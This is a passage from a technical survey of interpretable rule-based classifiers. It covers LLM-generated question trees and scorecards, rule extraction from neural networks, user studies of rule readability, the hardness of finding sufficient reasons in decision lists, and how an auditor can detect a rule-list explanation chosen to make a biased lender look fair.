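The two-stage models did about as well as prompting, or better, on every task except news topics. On film reviews, they also eliminated the 20-point deficit of rules based on words. But RuleFit, applied to word weights, beat the average question tree on tuberculosis and on attempts to bypass safety rules. The two published tuberculosis descriptions share whole phrases, such as a heavy pain in the left temple, which suggests they came from a template. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the strongest of the four language models, the question tree beat RuleFit on all five tasks.

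RuleFit's rules are also harder to read than one might expect. One condition is "nasal ≤ 0.238", where the number is a weight based on how often the word appears in this text and in others. On the tuberculosis data, the question trees needed about three questions per prediction, and each question was a short English sentence.

Butler and colleagues used test sets of only about 100 texts each, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of up to five points, and the lead on emotions could be chance. The credit task is also a poor use of the method, because its texts are the FICO records from the previous section, converted from a table. One of the learned questions is whether the share of credit in use is above 40, which a program can check without error. Two short rules applied directly to the table reached about 72%, although they had more training data.

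*Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a rare outcome, using profiles of 8,204 startup founders, 158 of whom built very successful companies. A language model wrote the questions. The final scorecard typically had eight, and a founder needed six "yes" answers to be shortlisted. About 10% of the shortlisted founders succeeded, compared with 8% of those picked by o3, a reasoning model that saw a few examples. However, o3 found 20% of all the successful founders, while the scorecard found only 8%. On a measure that combines both percentages but gives more weight to the first (precision), the difference could have been due to chance.

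Counting the "yes" answers worked as well as learning a weight for each question. With only 15 successes in the data, counting also led to a more stable choice of questions. Two folds shared about half of their questions with counting, compared with 13% for the weighted models. Precision rose to 16% when an investor replaced eight of the candidate questions with their own, though this gain, too, could be due to chance.

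The cost and running time depend mostly on the number of calls to the language model. Butler and colleagues needed about 5,000 calls for training, then one per prediction, which is also what direct prompting needs. Griffin and colleagues made a separate call for each question about each founder. This cost about $21 and would take 67 hours if the calls were made one at a time, compared with one to two hours for direct prompting.

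There is less evidence on how rule-based methods compare with fine-tuned models. Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, found that a few features generated by a language model predicted about as well as SciBERT, a neural model for scientific text. Grari and colleagues describe their trees as competitive with BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Neither result shows how these methods compare with a large 2026 model fine-tuned on the same task.

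### What stays hidden in the first stage

The rules show how the answers lead to a decision, but not how the language model reached those answers. At the extreme, a tree could consist of the single question "Is this review positive?" It would be short, readable and accurate, but the language model would make the whole decision. A useful question is therefore about something a person can check in the text without knowing the label.

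Wrong answers from the language model also change what a rule means. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients recently had a fall, and 60 of those 100 return to hospital, as do 90 of the other 900. The model finds 90 of the 100 falls and wrongly reports a fall for 45 other patients. If these errors are unrelated to the outcome, about 58 of the 135 patients with a reported fall return, or 43%, compared with 60% of the patients who actually fell.

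A list trained on human readers' answers would show a risk of 60%, which is too high for the patients it flags. A list trained on the language model's answers would show 43%, which is right for patients the model reports as having fallen but too low for those who actually fell. The second list is safer to use, as long as its condition reads "the model reports a fall" and the same model supplies the answers when the list is used.

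Errors add up along a path. If three answers are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. A scorecard is less sensitive to errors, because a wrong answer changes the decision only when the total is close to the threshold.

Because a scorecard can reach the same decision with some inputs wrong, bad features can go unnoticed. Gao and colleagues took scorecards whose 16 yes-or-no inputs were originally measured inside a network and trained a small text model to supply those inputs instead. The model got all 16 right for only 18% of texts, but 88% of the decisions stayed the same. In one example, it dropped a positive cue and added seven negative ones, which moved the score from −2.3 to −8.8 without changing the decision.

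When the researchers also trained the text model to match the network's verdicts, the inputs became less accurate, but the final decisions agreed with the network more often, 93.3% of the time instead of 91.1%. Good final accuracy is therefore no evidence that the stated reasons are true. Butler and colleagues likewise recommend validating the answers separately, and Griffin and colleagues note that nobody independently verified theirs. A basic audit has five steps:

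1. Draw a few hundred texts from every class, and have people answer the questions without seeing the model's answers.
2. Count wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately for each question and class. Ten errors in 200 answers mean a true error rate of roughly 3% to 9%.
3. Put the human answers through the same rules and count how many decisions change.
4. Check how often "no" means "the text doesn't mention it". Griffin and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no", which merges the two.
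5. Repeat the audit whenever the language model or the source of the texts changes.

Looking at each class separately matters for the decisions too. On the credit data, the prompted model classified 81% of applicants as risky when only half were. A reader who saw only its 51% accuracy could have concluded that the task was hard.

The same two-stage design works for images: a network predicts named concepts, and rules classify the image from those. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used FLARE for the second stage. With predicted concepts, FLARE had a macro-F1 of 43.9 on 200 kinds of bird, compared with 43.6 for logistic regression and 23.0 for NeuRules, the ordered list. On skin diagnoses, FLARE scored 45.4, logistic regression 36.5 and NeuRules 26.2. FLARE's skin score fell to 35.1 when it was trained on true concepts and tested on predicted ones, which fits the advice to train on the kind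 of input the model will receive in use. But logistic regression did slightly better when trained on true concepts, so it's worth testing both.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

A third option is to train a network first and then convert it into rules. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, do this exactly for small networks on tables of categories. In their example, a network predicts whether a tomato is ripe from two hidden neurons, which simplify to

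*n*₁ = max(0, 3·red + medium + big − 3)

*n*₂ = max(0, red + medium + big − 1)

Each word equals 1 if it applies and 0 if not, and the network predicts "ripe" when *n*₁ + *n*₂ is at least 1. For a red, medium tomato, both neurons equal 1, so the prediction is "ripe". For a small red tomato, or a yellow one of any size, both equal 0. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule "if red and not small, ripe; else not ripe".

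The method works because each neuron is a simple sum within any group of cases that switch on the same neurons, but the number of groups grows quickly. Lal and Mithal's test networks had only nine hidden neurons, yet the exact conversion produced up to 12,802 rules. Lal and Mithal then kept only the rules that applied to at least one training example. *Fidelity* is the share of test cases for which the rules and the network give the same prediction.

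| Dataset | Exact rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of the kept rules | Fidelity where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery applications | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

An auditor most wants to understand the network's mistakes, but on the last two datasets the shortened lists reproduced only about half of them. These figures are rough because the published shares for cars are consistent with a total of only 13 mistakes.

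How often a rule list agrees with a network has to be measured separately from their accuracy. If each is right 90% of the time on a task with two labels, they may agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of cases.

A language model has too many neurons and possible inputs for exact conversion, so Gao and colleagues approximate it. They translate signals inside the network into words from its vocabulary, choose the 16 that best separate its predictions, and fit a scorecard to them. On the six tasks with two labels, the scorecards matched the network's predictions 88.8% of the time on average, ranging from 75.0% on sarcasm to 98.3% on spam. When the network was wrong, they matched its predictions only 66% of the time.

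A reader who took the words in such a scorecard literally would misunderstand the rule. Each word is the name of a signal, and on average, only about 10% of the signals occurred in texts that contained the word. For example, in a post that called a film "soooo bad", the signal named "amazing" was active at "soooo".

Fidelity matters most when the network stays in use and the rules are supposed to explain it. Someone who plans to use the rules alone can judge them by their accuracy, as with any other transparent model. Training on a network's predictions may even make them more accurate. In Lal and Mithal's tests, a decision tree trained on the network's labels beat one trained on the true labels by up to four percentage points on three of the four datasets, and matched it on the fourth.

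## Checking that people can read and verify the rules

Rule learners usually treat a model as readable if it has few rules and few conditions. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people a model and asking questions with right and wrong answers. The results mostly favour short models. But people have done worse with ordered lists than with unordered sets, and in one large experiment, seeing how a model worked made people less likely to correct its mistakes.

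### Lists compared with sets and tables

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec tested Interpretable Decision Sets on 47 students in a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either an unordered set of rules or a Bayesian rule list, both learned from medical records covering six diseases. The students answered ten true-or-false questions on whether a few given facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a disease. For two more questions, they wrote a description of the patients with a particular disease.

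| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The set had 12 rules and the list 11, so the number of rules can't explain the gap. Students who read the list often forgot that a rule applies only when the earlier ones fail. Some described one disease as the absence of another.

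The size of the gap depends on the task. It is hard to describe everyone with a given disease from a list whose rules predict four diseases, and it would probably be easier with two labels. The list also left out two rare blood cancers. The times for the list are uncertain because they are based on only about eight descriptions (17% of about 47).

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) surveyed 70 undergraduates, who had to understand a model and use it on two cases. They were least accurate with lists from Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists and most accurate with two kinds of rule set, although a list should be better suited to predicting the outcome for one complete case, since the reader can stop at the first match. The order of the rules can't be the whole explanation, because the students did better with CBA, which also produces ordered lists. They were faster with the Bayesian lists than with the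 models from CBA and RIPPER, which have no prior favouring small models.

A decision table gives the prediction for every combination of conditions, so readers don't have to follow rules in order. Huysmans and colleagues' *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) found that people doing a credit-scoring task were more accurate with tables than with trees or rules, and preferred tables. But a full table for ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 entries, so tables suit only very small models.

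Decision lists are easier than neural networks to work through by hand. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people completed five prompts faster with a decision list or a tree than with a neural network, and rated both easier to use and interpret. This is an easy standard to meet, since nobody proposes that people calculate a network's output themselves.

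### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity matter. Its handwritten rule sets described which meals and medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The figures below are the average extra time per question, with a range where the meal and medicine versions differed.

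| Change to the rule set | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more combination of conditions to work out first | about 6 seconds |
| Defining those combinations separately, under a name | 8–13 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 0.9–1.9 seconds, possibly chance |

Moving a combination into a separate definition shortens the rules, but readers took longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, though they didn't test this. The result may not apply to names that readers already know, such as "heart failure" for a doctor. The effect of extra rules was statistically clear in only one version, and the paper's text and results table differ on which one.

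None of these changes had a reliable effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a changed fact would change the answer than to make a prediction, and they made more mistakes. The analysis covers only 367 of the 900 people recruited, because nearly all the others failed the practice questions. Some of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid, but untrained members of the public would still do worse than the people in the published results.

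The team's conference paper, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), notes that some earlier studies found larger models harder to follow, while others found that they could be easier to understand. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions of interpretability, so both findings may be right. A very short model is quick to apply, but it may leave out something the reader expects to see.

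Two papers from 2026 still measure readability by formula. Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, combine the stability, compactness and complexity of the rules into one score. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, counts the conditions a reviewer must read, and says user studies are still needed to show how the count affects review time and decisions. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that such a count can mislead, because an extra combination added about five times as much to readers' time as an extra rule.

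### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a transparent model helps people notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw the weights or didn't. All versions gave the same prediction for each apartment, so only the presentation differed.

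People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely. The first experiment also included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's prices were far too high. People who could see the weights corrected these prices less than people who couldn't.

Information overload is the likely cause. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference. In the third, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

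The participants were members of the public using linear models, so the result may not carry over to a doctor with a three-rule list. But someone busy checking which rule applies could likewise fail to notice that the patient is unlike anyone the rules describe. This is a good reason to test separately whether people can find errors and whether they can follow the rules.

### What "else" hides

A rule far down a list looks simpler than it is, because it applies only if every rule above it has failed. Suppose a hospital uses this list to predict whether patients will return within 30 days:

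1. If the patient is over 80 and lives alone, predict a return.
2. Otherwise, if the admission was planned, predict no return.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has heart failure, predict a return.
4. Otherwise, if the patient walks unaided, predict no return.
5. Otherwise, predict a return.

A 70-year-old woman lives with her daughter, came in as an emergency, has no heart failure and walks unaided. Rule 4 captures her, but "she walks unaided" doesn't fully explain the prediction, because another emergency patient who walks unaided but has heart failure would get the opposite prediction.

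To justify her prediction, a reader has to show that the earlier rules predicting a return don't apply to her. Her age alone excludes rule 1, and having no heart failure excludes rule 3. Rule 2 doesn't matter, because it also predicts no return. A full reason is therefore "80 or under, no heart failure, and walks unaided". Replacing her age with "doesn't live alone" gives a second reason of the same length.

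The prediction would change if she developed heart failure, could no longer walk unaided, or were both over 80 and living alone, but rule 4 itself includes none of these conditions.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec account for order by adding the conditions of all earlier rules to a rule's own. By that count, rule 4 has five conditions, although three facts are enough here. On their medical data, the average was 8.5 conditions for the list and 3.2 for the set.

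The order of the rules matters less when a list changes its prediction only once. Readers can understand each rule in the Broward County list on its own, and only the default depends on the others. For the 30-year-old woman with three prior offences, her age and record are enough to explain the prediction of "no arrest". When a list gives a different risk on every line, as the stroke list does, readers have to consider all the earlier rules to understand a given line.

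### How hard it is to find a reason

A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. It is irreducible if dropping any one fact breaks the guarantee. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proved that no algorithm can find an irreducible reason in polynomial time for every decision list, unless P = NP. Finding the shortest reason is at least as hard, because the shortest reason is always irreducible. For decision trees, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an irreducible reason.

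A related proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying every statement in a collection. Each statement becomes a rule that predicts "no" when the statement is false. For example, "A or B or not C" becomes "if not A, not B and C, predict no". The list ends with "otherwise, yes", so it predicts "yes" only for a case that satisfies every statement. Finding out whether the list can ever predict "yes" therefore means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution. Such puzzles are NP-complete, so a fast method for all of them would prove P = NP. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) proved that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a list's prediction can be changed at all.

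These results concern the worst case, and real lists are much easier. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used CN2 to learn 360 lists from 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules each. For every list, a laptop found all the irreducible reasons for every case in the dataset within the half-hour limit. They left out newer learners of sparse lists because those lists have only a couple of rules, too few to pose an interesting problem. A person could check the whole Broward County list by hand, because only two sexes, three age groups and three ranges of prior offences matter, which gives 18 combinations.

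Readers still can't be expected to find an irreducible reason in a long list. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev tested a simple procedure that someone could follow by hand, which takes the conditions of the rule that applies and adds one failed condition from each earlier rule. On the worst dataset, about half of the facts in the average reason were unnecessary. Some of these could be avoided by skipping earlier rules with the same prediction. For the 70-year-old, the procedure would unnecessarily add "the admission wasn't planned".

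Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that even supposedly interpretable models need software to explain their predictions. This is reasonable for a list of 50 rules, but their standard is strict because it excludes any unnecessary fact from an explanation. An explanation with an extra fact is longer but still correct, and anyone who only wants to check a prediction can work down the list.

### Rules that pull in opposite directions

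Models that add up points from many rules avoid the problem of order, but their individual predictions are hard to trace for another reason. In August 2026, Krishnamoorthy examined three such methods on five datasets: RuleFit; FIGS, which adds up small trees; and SIRUS, which averages rules that recur in a random forest.

The clearest example came from RuleFit on data about crabs, where two rules set slightly different limits on the same three columns. Each rule covered 38 crabs in the training data, and 36 crabs satisfied both. One rule contributed −1.23 to the score and the other +0.17. Someone who read only the second rule would conclude that these crabs get a higher score, although the two rules together lower it by 1.06.

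The average number of RuleFit rules that applied to a test case ranged from 7 to 19 across the five datasets, and one case had 35. Many of these rules were nearly the same. For example, seven rules on the crab data used the same two columns with different thresholds. One rule also often covered only cases that another rule already covered.

A reader who adds everything up will get the right answer, but no single rule shows how the model scores a group overall. Krishnamoorthy used one training split per dataset and gives examples of conflicting rules without saying how common they are. He also has a competing method, which allows each original column to appear in only one tree. Applying that restriction to every term in the model lowered its AUC by 1.8 points on average. A less drastic remedy is to merge rules that cover nearly the same cases, refit the weights, and check whether accuracy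 falls.

### A fair-looking list for an unfair model

Some rule models are built only to explain a black-box model. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), for example, learn compact rule sets that match its predictions as closely as possible. Often many rule sets match them about equally well, so whoever publishes the explanation can choose among them.

When Krishnamoorthy removed one feature from his breast-tumour model and refitted it, a rule that used "radius error" became one that used "area error", and both rules picked out exactly the same cases. That substitution is harmless, but a company could make a similar one to hide a feature that would look bad.

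Suppose a lender's black box approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The lender fits many short rule lists to these decisions, keeps those that agree with the black box at least 90% of the time, and publishes the one with the smallest gap. A list that refuses 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the refused women has 250 approvals in each group, so it looks fair, yet it still agrees with the black box on 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

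In general, a list with no gap can agree with the black box on at most this share of cases:

maximum agreement = 1 − *g* × *s*

where *g* is the black box's gap and *s* is the smaller group's share of applicants. With equal groups and a gap of 20 points, the maximum is 90%. If the smaller group makes up only 10% of applicants, it is 98%. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence of fairness, especially for minorities. A short list that reaches the maximum may not exist, but a lender can search the Rashomon set of near-equal lists for one that comes close.

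An auditor who sees only the published list can't detect this, so the audit has to start from the black box's own decisions:

- Calculate approval rates for each group from the real decisions. In the example, this reveals the 20-point gap immediately.
- Count disagreements separately for each group and direction. Here the list is more generous than the black box to 50 women and less generous to none, while for men the pattern is reversed. Random errors would go both ways.
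- Refit lists to the same decisions and compare their gaps. If most lists with 90% agreement have gaps of 15 to 20 points and the published one has none, the lender should explain the choice.
- If the lender says the list itself makes the decisions, run it on past applications. Every result should match, apart from recorded overrides.

A rule list can disagree with the model it explains in a one-sided way without any bad intent, because a short list may lack the condition that causes the unfair decisions. The list is misleading whether or not anyone intended it, and Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another fully applies.

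### A test to run before publishing a list

The test should measure whether people can predict the model's output, find an error in the rules, and say what would change a decision. The team should set the pass marks before fitting the model, or it will be tempted to lower them for a list it already likes. The marks below are suggestions, and a team should raise them where mistakes have serious consequences.

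1. **Recruit the people who will use the list.** Thirty nurses tell a hospital more than thirty data scientists. Count everyone who takes part, including those who fail the practice questions.
2. **Set the maximum length with made-up lists.** Write lists of two, five and ten rules, the lengths that Lage and colleagues used for their sets, and find the longest that readers can handle. Use that length as a firm limit when fitting the real model.
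3. **Ask for predictions.** Give each reader about ten complete cases, chosen so that every rule and the default apply equally often. A random sample might contain hardly any cases for the lower rules, where order causes the most trouble. Require 90% correct overall and at least 80% for every line.
4. **Plant an error.** Reverse a threshold, swap a label or move an exception below the general rule. Show half the readers the faulty list and half the correct one, because some people will report an error in anything. If 20 of 30 readers find the error but 12 of 30 report one in the correct list, readers are barely checking. Aim for at least 80% detection and no more than 10% false alarms.
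5. **Include some odd cases.** Choose a few patients for whom the list is clearly wrong, and ask readers what they would do. Have half of them write down their own judgement before they see the prediction. If that group corrects more mistakes, build the step into everyday use.
6. **Ask what would change the decision.** Have readers name one smallest change that would reverse a prediction, and check the answers by computer. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) used a related question, which asked people to identify the patients for whom smoking is relevant to the prediction. Expect lower scores here than for plain predictions. A pass mark of 75% is reasonable, or higher if staff must advise people on how to get a different result.

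Testing thirty readers gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 27 of them succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 74% to 97%, so a team that needs to be confident the rate is at least 80% should recruit more. If the list fails, the mistakes usually show what to change. Errors on the lower rules suggest using a shorter list or an unordered set. If readers keep misreading one particular condition, it probably needs rewording. After any change to the rules, the team should test again with new readers, since the first group has already learned the old list.
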